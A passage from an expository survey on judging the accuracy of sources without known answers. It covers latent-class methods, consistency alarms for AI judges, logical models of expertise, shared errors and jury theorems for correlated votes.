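Good additional sources make the problem easier. When every source is equally accurate in all states, Zhang and colleagues divide by the strongest correlation between two other sources. Their method needs three good sources, so the number of cases that their proof requires then depends on the third-best. This number grows at least as fast as the inverse sixth power of that source's distance from chance, although they say that such constants might be improvable. Prior knowledge also helps with small collections. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical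 Ratings* describes software for the Dawid-Skene model that accepts prior information about raters' quality or common mistakes, and demonstrates it on anaesthetists' ratings of patients.

More cases improve the estimated error rates, but labelling each case correctly also requires enough sources. Zhang and colleagues define D as the expected amount by which a report from an average source shifts the log-odds towards the correct state. With 1/(4D) sources or fewer, every method mislabels at least a fixed fraction of cases in the worst case, even when the error rates are known. This limit is about 12 sources if each has an accuracy of 0.55, and about 312 if each has an accuracy of 0.51.

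### Average disagreement

A much simpler method ranks sources by how far their answers are, on average, from everyone else's. Meir, Amir and colleagues (2019), in *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity*, show when this works. Suppose two independent sources have error rates f and g on yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is correct. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability f + g − 2fg. If the average error rate of the other sources is μ, a source with error rate f therefore has an expected average disagreement of

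μ + (1 − 2μ)f

This increases with f when μ is below 1/2. At μ = 1/2 it is the same for all sources, and above 1/2 the ranking of sources reverses.

In the running example, A disagrees with the others on 34.4% of claims on average, B on 36.0% and C on 39.6%. This is the correct order, but the differences are small. B's error rate is ten percentage points higher than A's, but its average disagreement is only 1.6 points higher.

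The method can fail when sources have different error rates in the two states. Suppose 60% of claims are true, nine sources have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.2, and a tenth has 0.8 for both. The tenth source is wrong on 20% of claims and the others on 38%. But the tenth has an average disagreement with the other sources of about 43%, compared with about 26% for each of the nine, because the nine share a tendency to say yes. Ranking the sources by covariances would put the tenth first, given enough data, because subtracting each source's average report removes that tendency.

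Without assumptions about the pattern of errors, Meir and colleagues can guarantee only that a source with more than nine times the average error has a higher expected disagreement than a source with less than the average. They prove that no stronger guarantee of this kind is possible. For yes-or-no questions, no source can have more than nine times the average error once the average error rate exceeds 1/9, as it does in the running example, so the guarantee never applies.

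The method's main advantage is that it needs only a measure of distance between answers, so it also applies to rankings, numbers or diagrams. For numerical answers, one version gives the same result as weighting sources by their distance from the simple average. Meir and colleagues found a nearly linear relation between average disagreement and actual error in both simulated and real data, including a task in which people matched the fields of two databases. They report that weighting sources by average disagreement improved accuracy in many kinds of task and outperformed methods designed for specific tasks.

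### Error counts consistent with the reports

*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) treats a collection of reports as a finite test and estimates the sources' scores on it, without assuming an underlying probability distribution. For three yes-or-no sources, the data are eight counts, one for each pattern of reports. If the errors are uncorrelated within the test, algebraic equations reduce the possible scores to two sets, as in the closed-form solution.

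Some solutions to the equations can't describe an actual test. The prevalence among 1,000 claims must be a whole number of thousandths, but the equations involve a square root and can produce irrational or even imaginary numbers. Such a result shows that the sources' errors were correlated. An irrational number is only weak evidence of a serious problem, because even unrelated sources will have slightly correlated errors in a finite test. Majority voting can't reveal correlated errors this way, because its estimates always look possible, like the 62.6% prevalence in the running example.

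Corrada-Emmanuel used these impossible results to reject groups of three classifiers on three datasets. He also rejected groups whose estimates were too far from a surface that must contain the true scores, no matter how correlated the classifiers' errors are. The remaining groups' estimates were sometimes accurate to about 1%, but even small correlations could make the estimates very inaccurate near certain combinations of scores.

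His later work drops the assumption of uncorrelated errors. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) asks which scores are logically possible given the reports. Suppose a source judges ten claims, accepting four and rejecting six. Without these totals, 286 combinations of the number of true claims, correct acceptances and correct rejections are possible. The source can't have more than four correct acceptances or six correct rejections, which leaves 210. The number of true claims must also equal the correct acceptances plus the wrong rejections. For example, if three acceptances and one rejection were correct, five rejections were wrong, so eight claims are true. This leaves 35 combinations, ranging from all ten judgments being correct to none.

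Disagreement between sources sets a minimum on their average error rate. When two sources disagree on a yes-or-no claim, exactly one of them is wrong. In the running example, the three sources are unanimous on 45% of claims, so at least one source is wrong on each of the other 55%. Their average error rate must therefore be at least 18.3%, however their errors are correlated. The actual average is 24%. If the sources had agreed on every claim, their reports would have been consistent with all three always being right and with all three always being wrong.

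This reasoning can be used to build an alarm for AI judges. The user sets a minimum standard, and a computer checks whether any possible answer key would allow every judge to meet it. If none would, at least one judge must have failed, and the alarm goes off. The alarm therefore has no false positives, as Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) explains in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, but it doesn't identify which judges failed. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) leaves users to decide how much disagreement is too much for their application.

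One of his examples uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a grader prefers the first of two answers, prefers the second or declares a tie. The benchmark's creators made these choices 5, 10 and 10 times, and GPT-4 made them 4, 18 and 3 times. Suppose each grader is right on at least 70% of the cases of each kind. Since GPT-4 chose the first answer four times and declared three ties, the first answer can be better in at most five cases, and at most four can be real ties. The creators chose the second answer ten times, so it can be better in at most 14 cases. These limits add up to only 23 of the 25 comparisons, so at least one grader must be right less than 70% of the time on some kind of case.

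Corrada-Emmanuel reports that any standard above about 46% would set off the alarm. But the totals he gives are consistent with both graders being right on at least two-thirds of each kind, if the correct verdicts number 6, 15 and 4. Measured against human experts' judgments, which he uses as the correct answers, GPT-4 was right on only about 14% of ties. Two graders that made identical mistakes would never set off the alarm.

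## Sources that cannot tell some states apart

Some sources have fewer possible reports than there are states. Suppose that claims can be true, false or undecidable, and that a source can only say yes or no. It says yes to 90% of true claims, 20% of false ones and 50% of undecidable ones. Even an observer who knows these rates can't work out how common each state is from the share of yes answers, because one number can't determine three shares. If the source says yes to 61% of a large collection, the share of undecidable claims could be anything from zero to 72.5%.

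Nötzel and Swetly show that a second report on every claim can solve this problem. It has to be conditionally independent of the first and have the same error rates. The observer then also learns how often both reports are yes. If t, f and u are the shares of true, false and undecidable claims, then:

- share of claims with a yes in the first report = 0.9t + 0.2f + 0.5u
- share of claims with a yes in both reports = 0.81t + 0.04f + 0.25u

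If 61% of reports are yes and both reports are yes for 46.7% of claims, the collection must be 50% true claims (t = 0.5), 30% false claims (f = 0.3) and 20% undecidable claims (u = 0.2). If no claims were undecidable, the same 61% would mean that both reports were yes for 49.1% of claims. The actual figure is lower because the two reports disagree on half of undecidable claims, compared with 18% of true claims and 32% of false ones.

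The method works whenever the three probabilities of yes differ. Suppose instead that the source says yes to 20% of undecidable claims, the same rate as for false ones. Then f and u have the same coefficient in every equation, including those for any further reports. The observer can still find the share of true claims, but cannot find the separate shares of false and undecidable claims, however many reports the source gives.

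The same condition applies to individual claims. With the original rates, a long series of independent reports on one claim would reveal its state, because the source would say yes about 90%, 50% or 20% of the time. Two yeses leave some doubt, since the claim is then true with probability 0.87 and undecidable with probability 0.11. If the rates for false and undecidable claims were equal, even an endless series of reports could not distinguish them.

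Nötzel and Swetly prove that, for L states and reports that can each take L′ values, L(L′ − 1) reports per case are enough to recover the prevalences if no two states give the same distribution of reports. With three states and yes-or-no reports, three reports per case are therefore guaranteed to be enough, although two were enough in the example. The error matrix for a single report doesn't have to be invertible, because repeated reports provide the missing equations.

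An observer who doesn't know the error rates needs more reports. When there are two states, Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, require three independent reports per case from the same yes-or-no source. Three states require five reports, because the observer has to find three probabilities of yes and two independent prevalences, and n reports from one source supply only n independent numbers, since only the count of yeses matters. With three states, five different yes-or-no sources are also enough for almost all error rates, but four are not, as Goodman's example in Allman and colleagues showed. But asking one source several times may not produce independent reports. Zhang and Martinez found strong correlations between repeated answers from each of the seven language models they tested.

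### When all the sources miss the same distinction

An observer may not know that there is a third state. Suppose that in the running example 60% of claims are true, as before, but only 25% are false and 15% are undecidable. Suppose also that A, B and C all treat undecidable claims exactly as they treat false ones. The eight patterns of reports then occur in the same proportions as when 40% of claims were false, so the three-source theorem gives a prevalence of 60% and the original error rates. These figures are correct for the distinction between true claims and all others, but the observer cannot tell from the reports that the others are of two kinds.

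Nötzel and Swetly's theorem concerns three or more conditionally independent sources that have fewer possible reports than there are states. If all the sources fail to distinguish the same states, their reports look like those of sources that can identify every state in a world with fewer states. Nötzel and Swetly call this a "perfect conspiracy", although the sources needn't have communicated. Extra sources don't help if they also fail to distinguish those states. Correlation between the sources' reports isn't enough either. In one example with four states, every source identifies two states perfectly but responds identically to the other two. Any number of such sources would leave the prevalences of those two states unknown.

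The theorem also states the converse, that coarse sources whose reports fit the simpler world must all erase the same distinction. This part is wrong. Suppose A and B treat undecidable claims as false ones, but C accepts 25% of false claims and 65% of undecidable ones. Among claims that aren't true, C's overall acceptance rate is

(0.25 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.65) / 0.4 = 0.4

which is the same as before. A and B respond identically to false and undecidable claims, so their reports are unrelated to which of these claims C accepts. All eight shares therefore stay the same, and the observer would overlook the third state even though C responds to it.

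Nötzel and Swetly suggest that a wary observer add new sources, in the hope of finding one that doesn't take part in the conspiracy. The example shows that one such source may not be enough. Suppose the observer adds a fourth source, D, with the same error rates as C. The observer can calculate C's apparent rates from the reports of A, B and C, and D's from those of A, B and D. If there were only two states, these rates would imply that C and D both accept the same claim 35.8% of the time. They actually do so 37.3% of the time, because each tends to accept undecidable claims. This discrepancy shows that the simpler model is wrong, but C and D could also produce it with only two states if they shared an error.

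### Expertise without probabilities

Random errors were useful in the example with two reports because undecidable claims produced more inconsistent answers. A source without random errors gives no such clue, so if it can't tell two states apart, repeating the question won't distinguish them. Singleton and Booth's logical model describes sources of this kind.

In this model, a source's expertise is a *partition* of the possible states, a division of them into groups that don't overlap. The source can tell two states apart if and only if they are in different groups. It has expertise on a statement if no group mixes states where the statement is true with states where it is false.

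*A Logic of Expertise* (Singleton, 2021) develops this idea for a single source and connects it to knowledge. A source has expertise on a statement if, in every state where the statement is true, the source would know that it is true. Expertise is therefore a property of the source that doesn't depend on the actual state or on whom the observer trusts.

An honest source can still make false reports about matters beyond its expertise. In Singleton's example, an economist reports that a vaccination programme will help the economy to recover and that the vaccine can cause health problems. The economy will recover, but the vaccine is harmless. Because the economist isn't an expert on health, they can't distinguish the actual state from one in which the whole report is true. Singleton calls a report *sound* if it is true in some state that the source can't distinguish from the actual one. In Singleton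 and Booth's model, each source reports everything it can't rule out, so it makes every sound report and no others.

In the earlier example of two patients who may have conditions p and q, the doctor's groups are "neither" and "only p, only q or both". The technician's groups are "only p or both" and "only q or neither". Patient A has only q, and patient B has both conditions.

| Patient | States the doctor can't rule out | States the technician can't rule out | States that remain |
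|---|---|---|---|
| A | only p, only q, both | only q, neither | only q |
| B | only p, only q, both | only p, both | only p, both |

The remaining states are those that neither source can rule out. The doctor and the technician have no further reports that could settle whether patient B has q.

### What the reports can settle

Singleton and Booth take their standard of success from formal learning theory, which developed from E. M. Gold's 1967 work on "identification in the limit". Reports arrive one at a time in an endless sequence, and after each one a method selects a set of possible worlds, where a world consists of the state of every case and the partition of every source. The method solves a question if, from some point onwards, all the worlds it selects give the correct answer. The observer may never know that the method has reached that point.

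A question is *solvable* if some method finds the answer in this way whichever world is actual. Singleton and Booth prove that a question is solvable exactly when it has the same answer in any two worlds with the same reports. Two worlds have the same reports when, in every case, each source is unable to rule out the same states in both worlds. A method can't give different answers in two such worlds, because it receives identical information. If two worlds have different reports, a method can eventually tell them apart. The proof relies on the number of worlds being finite, and Singleton and Booth leave the infinite case open.

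This standard is too demanding for ordinary factual questions. Even "does patient A have p?" is unsolvable, because in one possible world nobody has any expertise and the reports are the same whatever the answer. Singleton and Booth therefore also ask what the reports can establish in a particular world, such as the one with the doctor and the technician.

In a given world, the reports determine a case's state exactly when the true statements within the expertise of at least one source together settle every question about the case. For patient A, the doctor has expertise on "p or q" and the technician on "not p". Both statements are true, and together they imply that the patient has q but not p. For patient B, the corresponding true statements are "p or q" and "p", which leave open whether the patient has q.

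Several sources can identify the state together even if each one knows little. Suppose a patient may have any combination of ten conditions, and each of ten technicians can test for a different condition. Each technician divides the 1,024 possible combinations into only two groups, but together they can identify the patient's exact combination.

How much we can learn about what a source can distinguish depends on which cases occur. Each case reveals only the group in the source's partition that contains the case's actual state. The reports determine the whole partition exactly when these groups leave out at most one possible state. Patients A and B both reveal the doctor's group of three states, so the remaining state, "neither", must form its own group. For the technician, the two patients reveal different groups that together cover all four states. The reports on patients A and B therefore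 determine everything about this world except whether patient B has q.

If the cases leave two or more states uncovered, some of the source's expertise remains unknown. With three uncovered states, for example, the source might distinguish all of them, none of them, or any one from the other two, so there are five possible partitions.

A source that can distinguish many states sorts them into small groups, so each report rules out more possibilities but reveals less of the source's partition. A specialist who could recognise every combination of the ten conditions could diagnose any patient alone, but an observer would need reports on 1,023 patients with different combinations to confirm the full extent of this expertise. Somebody with no expertise can't help with any diagnosis, but a report on one patient is enough to show this, because that person considers every combination possible.

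Dividing the expertise among many narrow sources can make both tasks easy. The ten technicians can diagnose every patient, and two patients are enough to learn each technician's expertise, provided that one has all the conditions and the other has none.

### Why a method must presume expertise

Reports can prove that a source lacks expertise, but not that it has any. Suppose a source reports on whether a patient has p. Apart from trivial truths, it has so far reported only that the patient may have p. If the source is an expert, the patient must have p. If it isn't, the patient may or may not have p, and the source will eventually report that the patient may not have it.

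If a source is an expert, a method that waits for proof of expertise will never reach an answer, because a report showing a lack of expertise could always still arrive. For the same source, a method that presumes expertise is correct from the start. If the source isn't an expert, such a report eventually arrives and corrects the mistake.

Singleton and Booth prove that a method must take this kind of risk to solve every solvable question, provided it meets three mild conditions. It must treat logically equivalent reports alike, give the same result if the whole sequence of reports is repeated, and accept that no source reports something it could rule out. Such a method succeeds exactly when it satisfies a principle they call *Credulity*, which says that whenever the reports received so far could be complete, the method must conclude that each source can rule out everything it hasn't reported.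 Pure deduction isn't enough, because it never concludes more than the reports prove.

How a method presumes expertise also matters. One method that Singleton and Booth examine prefers worlds in which the sources are experts on as many individual conditions as possible. It fails for a source such as the doctor, who is an expert on "p or q" but not on p or q separately. The method counts the doctor as an expert on zero conditions, the same as a person who knows nothing. If the doctor is the only source, the method never rules out that the doctor knows nothing, so it can't conclude that patient A has at least one of the conditions.

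Counting the groups in each partition avoids this problem. The doctor's partition has two groups, while the partition of a person who knows nothing has only one, so a method that ranks partitions with more groups higher correctly identifies the doctor as having some expertise. Singleton and Booth show that this method succeeds in general. Another method that also succeeds scores each possible world by how many states the sources would have to confuse to make their reports, and selects the worlds with the lowest total.

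### Is it realistic to expect complete reports?

These results depend on each source eventually reporting everything it can't rule out, so each source must know the exact limits of its own knowledge. Singleton and Booth acknowledge that this is a very strong assumption. The doctor, for example, would have to report both that patient A may have p and that patient A may not have p, and do the same for q.

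Real sources usually report what they believe. A doctor who thinks that patient A probably has p may give that diagnosis without mentioning the alternatives. The model cannot represent the doctor's opinion that p is more likely than q, because it treats each state as either possible or ruled out.

Credulity, otherwise a strength, can become a weakness when reports are incomplete. In the example with one source and one condition, suppose the source can't detect p but believes the patient has it, and so never reports the alternative. A method that satisfies Credulity would conclude that the source is an expert and that the patient has p. If the patient doesn't have p, the method can never correct this mistake, because it never receives the report it would need to do so.

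Incomplete reports are less of a problem when the observer has already learned from other cases which states the source can tell apart. Suppose the observer has complete reports on patients A and B, and the technician then makes only one report on a third patient, that this patient may have both conditions. The observer knows that the technician can't tell "both" from "only p" but can tell it from the other two states, and can therefore conclude from this one report that the third patient has p.

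A completely reliable source can also replace some of the missing reports. *Who's the Expert?* (Singleton and Booth, 2022) includes such a source in an earlier version of the model, where a report says that something is true rather than merely possible. In the paper's example, Dr A says that patient 2 has condition X, and Dr B disagrees. A reliable blood test has shown that patient 1 has X, but Dr A turns out to have said that patient 1 didn't. Dr A therefore lacks expertise on X, so the observer may choose to believe Dr B about patient 2. This assumes that Dr B is an expert, which the test doesn't show. The 2024 model leaves out the reliable source because it would make finding the facts almost trivial.

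One mistake is enough to discredit Dr A because experts in this model are never wrong within their expertise. A test that gives the correct result 99% of the time would likewise count as having no expertise on the condition after its first error, although in a probabilistic model its results would remain strong evidence. The model also assumes that a source's expertise is the same in every case, which Singleton and Booth call a simplification. If the cases come from different times, a doctor who once failed to recognise X may since have learned to diagnose it.

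## Errors that sources share

When sources share an error, their agreement can make them look far more reliable than they are. Suppose that half of the claims in a large collection are true and that a rumour circulates about each claim. The rumour is right about 70% of true claims and 70% of false ones. No source examines the claims. Each source hears the rumour and passes it on, correctly 90% of the time and reversed 10% of the time, and these slips are independent. A source is right about a claim if it repeats a correct rumour or reverses a wrong one, so its accuracy is

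0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

If 101 sources with this accuracy erred independently, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Here the majority almost always agrees with the rumour, so it is right on only 70% of claims. Adding sources can't raise this figure, because a new source provides evidence only of what the rumour is, not of whether it is right.

The three-source method does not detect the shared error. With yes coded as +1 and no as −1, each source's reports average 0, each pair of sources has a covariance of 0.64, and the triple moment is 0. From these values, the formulas return the correct prevalence of 50%, but they also return a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 for each source, which are much too high. The 0.9 is how often each source repeats the rumour correctly.

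| | Three-source method | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity of each source | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.66, 0.66 |
| Accuracy of a majority of 3 | 97.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of a majority of 101 | over 99.9% | 70% |
| Probability that a claim is true if all three sources accept it | 0.999 | 0.699 |

### Why no test on the reports can expose the rumour

In a second hypothetical world, there is no rumour, and each source examines every claim and is independently right 90% of the time. Every pattern of reports has the same probability in both worlds, however many sources there are, so no test that uses only the reports can distinguish the two worlds.

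None of the checks from earlier sections detects the problem. With a hundred sources, any three give the same estimates of prevalence and error rates. The assumption that the sources are better than chance is also true. Three sources disagree on 27% of claims, which implies an average error rate of at least 9%, but the apparent rate of 10% and the actual rate of 34% are both above this minimum.

The rumour satisfies every assumption of the three-source theorem. It has two possible values, both values occur, the sources are independent once the rumour is known, and their error matrices for the rumour are invertible. The theorem therefore guarantees that the method will recover the rumour, so it is a mistake to call the result "truth".

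With enough sources, the observer can work out the rumour about nearly every claim. But the rumour is itself a single source of unknown reliability, and the reports are consistent with any level of accuracy it might have. If the rumour were always right, each source would be right 90% of the time, and if it were right half the time, the sources would be worthless. The observer needs evidence from outside the reports, such as verified answers, to tell these possibilities apart.

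More generally, the method finds whatever makes the reports independent, which need not be the state the observer asked about. Suppose three blood tests detect the same antibody, and their laboratory errors are independent. The method would reveal how many people have the antibody and how well each test detects it. But if the antibody remains in the blood for years after an infection, the number of people who have it is not the number who are infected now.

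In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) point out that Condorcet's independence assumption requires the state to be the latest common cause of the votes. In the rumour example, the state influences the rumour and the rumour influences the reports, so the rumour is the latest common cause.

### The effective number of votes

One way to measure the cost of shared errors is to ask how many uncorrelated votes would be equally informative. Suppose k sources are each right with probability p, and let r be the average correlation between two sources' errors. Each vote has a variance of p(1−p), and each of the k(k−1) ordered pairs of votes has an average covariance of r × p(1−p). Adding these terms and dividing by k² gives the variance of the share of correct votes:

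p(1−p) × (1 + (k−1)r) / k

For n uncorrelated votes the variance would be p(1−p)/n. The two variances are equal when

n = k / (1 + (k−1)r)

This is the *effective number of votes*. If r is positive and stays the same as k grows, it approaches a ceiling of 1/r.

| Average correlation of errors | 10 sources | 100 sources | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
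| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

In the rumour example, two sources are both wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If their errors were independent, it would be 0.34² = 0.116. Dividing the difference, 0.134, by the variance of a single source's error, 0.224, gives a correlation of 0.6. The average of the 101 sources' votes therefore has the same variance as the average of 1.66 uncorrelated votes.

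The effective number doesn't determine how often the majority is right, because it matches only the variance. Suppose that on 60% of claims all the sources copy a single source, which is right 66% of the time, and that on the other 40% they judge independently with the same accuracy. The individual accuracy and the correlation are the same as in the rumour example, so the effective number is too. But the majority of a large group is now right about 80% of claims instead of 70%, because it is almost always right when the sources judge independently.

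Kaniovski (2008) explains in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that individual accuracies and pairwise correlations usually leave many joint distributions possible. The majority's accuracy can vary widely among these distributions, even in a small group. If three voters are each right 60% of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.2, the majority's accuracy can be anything from 40.8% to 79.2%. At the lower extreme, almost always either all three voters are right or, more often, only one is. At the upper extreme, no voter is ever right alone, so every correct vote is part of a correct majority.

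One of Kaniovski's two theorems assumes that the only correlations are between pairs. Positive correlation then makes a competent majority less accurate, and the three voters' majority is right 61.9% of the time. His other theorem uses the distribution closest to independence in the least-squares sense. Correlation then has no effect on the majority's accuracy, which is 64.8%, the same as for independent votes.

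The effective number also does not show when extra votes make the majority less accurate. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, half of all problems are easy and half are difficult. Each voter has a 99% chance of being right on an easy problem and a 49% chance on a difficult one. A single voter is therefore right 74% of the time, but a majority of 101 voters is right only 71% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 only 51%, because a large group is almost certain to get the difficult problems wrong. As the group grows from 1 to 10,001 voters, the effective number of votes rises from 1 to about 3.

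An observer cannot calculate the effective number from the reports alone, because r is the correlation between errors, and the observer must know the state to recognise an error. Someone who trusted the three-source method in the rumour example would conclude that the errors were uncorrelated and that 101 sources were worth 101 votes. Estimates of r, including those for panels of language models, therefore require questions with known answers.

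### Jury theorems for dependent votes

The effective number does provide a guarantee. If V is the variance of the share of correct votes and p is above 1/2, a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability that the majority is wrong to at most

V / (V + (p − 1/2)²)

If p is 0.6 and the effective number is 100, V is 0.0024 and this limit is 19%. As the effective number grows without bound, V shrinks to zero and the probability that the majority is right approaches 1. Condorcet's limit still holds under some dependence, as long as the average correlation shrinks to zero as the group grows. In the rumour example the correlation stays at 0.6, and the inequality shows only that the majority is wrong at most 84% of the time.

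Krishna Ladha proved a theorem of this type in 1992. As Kaniovski summarises it, both of Condorcet's conclusions hold if the average correlation is below an upper bound, which is lower for larger groups. In *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (2017), Pivato extends the idea beyond yes-or-no votes. He shows that a suitably chosen voting rule converges to the correct answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows.

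Dietrich and List argue that real juries don't meet such conditions, because all the jurors see the same evidence and adding jurors doesn't add evidence. A large jury could be almost certain of the truth if every new juror examined the crime scene from a different position and found new independent evidence. Suppose the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. If we know that the defendant is innocent and that ten jurors have voted to convict, we should expect the eleventh to do the same, because the first ten votes are a sign that the evidence is misleading.

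In their model, the state influences the evidence and the evidence influences the votes. An ideal observer draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence without knowing the state. Each juror reaches that conclusion with a probability above 1/2, and the jurors are independent once the evidence is fixed. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority agrees with the ideal observer approaches 1. The majority's probability of being correct therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. The rumour example has the same structure, with the rumour as the evidence, so the probability of being correct there can't exceed 70%.

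The same limit applies to how confident anyone can be in the verdict. Let g be the probability of guilt before the trial. Let a be the probability that the evidence points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and let b be the probability that it does so if the defendant is innocent. After a unanimous guilty vote by a very large jury, the probability of guilt approaches

ga / (ga + (1−g)b)

If g is 0.5, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the result is 0.9. A court that required a probability above 0.95 could not convict the defendant, even if ten million jurors voted unanimously to convict.

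In a large jury, the size of the majority hardly matters either. If each juror interprets the evidence correctly with probability 0.9, a vote of about 90% for guilt already shows that the evidence favours guilt, and a unanimous vote adds nothing. In Condorcet's model, each extra vote in the margin raises the odds that the majority is right. If independent jurors were right 66% of the time and guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, a margin of ten votes would give odds of about 760 to 1. In the rumour example, the odds can't exceed 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1, whatever the margin.

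Dietrich and Spiekermann extend this reasoning from shared evidence to every common cause. They consider economic advisers who must say, at the end of 2007, whether a recession is coming. Even if the advisers can't communicate, they may depend on the same misleading data about banks or the same mistaken theory. Bad weather that gives them all headaches could also correlate their errors, although it is not evidence about the economy. Dietrich and Spiekermann use "the problem" to mean the state together with all such common causes, and assume that votes are independent given the problem.

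A different assumption about competence is then needed. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example with easy and difficult problems in which voters are right 74% of the time on average, but large groups do badly. They instead assume that accuracy on a problem tends to exceed 1/2, meaning that accuracy is at least as often above 1/2 by any given amount as below it by the same amount. The example doesn't satisfy this assumption because voters have an accuracy of 0.49 on half of all problems and never have an accuracy of 0.51.

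Under these two assumptions, a larger group is never less likely to be right than a smaller one, but its accuracy has a ceiling. The ceiling is the share of problems on which voters are better than chance, plus half the share on which they are exactly at chance. One distribution that Dietrich and Spiekermann use as an illustration is:

| Accuracy of each voter | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
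| Share of problems | 10% | 20% | 35% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

A single voter is right 57% of the time, and a very large group is right 65% of the time. In the rumour example, the sources are right 90% of the time when the rumour is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, so the theorem again gives 70%.

The theorem also changes the conclusions about how to improve a group's decisions. In Condorcet's model, a large group is nearly infallible without education or discussion, and discussion threatens the independence of the votes. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that education and discussion can both be valuable, because they can make voters better than chance on problems that the group would otherwise get wrong, something that adding voters can't do.

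### Sources in independent groups

In the rumour example, the state affects the reports only through a single rumour. Other kinds of dependence let the observer learn more from the reports. Suppose nine reporters work for three newspapers. Each newspaper has its own informant, who is right on 70% of claims, independently of the other two informants. Each newspaper also has three reporters, who repeat the informant's answer correctly 90% of the time.

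If an observer applies the three-source method to three reporters from the same newspaper, it returns a misleading accuracy of 0.9. If the observer picks one reporter from each newspaper, the covariance of each pair falls from 0.64 to 0.1024, and the method correctly returns 0.66. The observer can also use all nine reporters by grouping them by newspaper and treating each group's pattern of reports as a single report, as Allman and colleagues do. Errors within a group can then be correlated in any way. The method still needs three groups that are independent of one another given the state, and each group's reports must have different distributions for true and false claims.

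The extra assumption is that nothing except the state connects the groups. The covariances can show which reporters belong to the same group, but they can't confirm this assumption. If all three informants had heard the same older rumour, the method would recover that rumour instead of the truth.

*Identification of Multivariate Measurement Error Models* (Hu, 2025) proves similar results for continuous quantities. Suppose several hidden skills affect people's scores on three sets of tests. In Hu's main model, each score is a weighted sum of the skills plus an error. Errors within one set can be correlated in any way, but an error in one set must average zero whatever the skills and the errors in the other two sets are.

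Hu averages the products of three scores, one from each set, and arranges the averages in a three-way table. The table has the same mathematical form as the distribution of three sources' reports, so Kruskal's condition applies, with skills in place of states and weights in place of error matrices. Three sets of four tests can therefore be enough to recover the weights for five skills, although no single set could separate all five. The weights are unique except for the order and scale of the skills.

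The method also requires each skill to have a nonzero third moment about its mean, which rules out symmetric distributions such as the normal. A further condition on the first three moments prevents products of different skills from contributing to the table. To recover the skills' full distribution as well as the weights, Hu assumes either that the skills are independent or that the tests satisfy stronger rank conditions. These linear results don't cover yes-or-no reports. An error shared by all three sets of tests would violate the assumption about errors and could look like another skill.

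### Modelling the dependence

Sometimes the observer knows enough about the hidden facts to model how they make reports dependent. Suppose one source reports every day on whether a patient has an infection that usually lasts several days. The reports are correlated because the patient's state changes slowly. But given today's state, the reports from yesterday, today and tomorrow are independent, so they can serve as three sources on today's state.

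This is a *hidden Markov model*, in which each state depends on the past only through the state before it, and each report depends only on the current state. Allman and colleagues use Kruskal's theorem to prove that such models are generically identifiable. With two states and yes-or-no reports, the joint distribution of three consecutive reports is enough. With four states, seven consecutive yes-or-no reports are enough, or three if each report can take four values. We can therefore learn a single source's error rates from its reports alone, up to label swapping, provided that the rates and the pattern of change stay constant. This would not work if today's state gave no information about tomorrow's.

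Dependence between different hidden facts can help in the same way. *Blessing of dependence* (2022) considers several yes-or-no facts, each with its own sources. Suppose doctors have two tests for one disease and two others for a second disease. Neither pair is enough on its own. But if the diseases tend to occur together, a test for the second is also weak evidence about the first, so it can act as the missing third source. If the diseases are unrelated, that test has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 for the first disease and adds nothing.

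The paper proves that with exactly two sources per fact, the model is identifiable only if the hidden facts are dependent. An observer can test for dependence by checking whether reports on different facts are correlated. But the model assumes that each source responds to only one fact and that the sources are independent once all the facts are known. A laboratory error that affected tests for both diseases would violate the independence assumption and could produce the correlation by itself.

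A model can also include the shared error itself. Suppose the sources' reports depend on both the rumour and their own examination of the claims. There are then four hidden states: true claims with a correct or a wrong rumour, and false claims with a correct or a wrong rumour. As in any model with four hidden states, five yes-or-no sources are enough for identification at almost all error rates, if they are independent within each state.

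The observer must still decide which classes contain the true claims. The class with the most yes reports might contain true claims that the rumour supports, and the class with the fewest, false claims that it contradicts. The other two classes would then be true claims that the rumour contradicts and false claims that it supports. Swapping the labels on these two classes swaps the roles of truth and rumour but leaves the reports unchanged. The observer therefore needs another assumption to tell these two classes apart, such as that the sources respond more strongly to the truth than to the rumour. If the sources don't respond to the truth at all, as in the original example, there are only two classes instead of four.

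### Voters in a network

Conversations between voters can also make their votes dependent. *Ranked Voting on Social Networks* (Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, 2015) builds on a model that Vincent Conitzer proposed in 2013 for questions with two answers. Each link in a network is a conversation that independently points to the correct answer with probability p > 1/2. Every voter adopts the answer that most of their conversations support, and the observer sees only the votes.

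If the observer knows the network, the correct weighting can differ from a simple majority. Suppose each conversation independently produces the correct answer with probability p, and each voter follows the majority of their conversations. Eight voters, in four pairs who talk only to each other, vote yes. Six others vote no. One of the six has talked to each of the other five, who have talked to nobody else. Yes wins 8 to 6, but the yes votes come from four conversations and the no votes from five. The votes are therefore p/(1−p) times as probable if the correct answer is no, or 1.5 times for p = 0.6. Conitzer showed that finding the more probable answer for general networks is #P-hard, so a fast method for all cases almost certainly doesn't exist.

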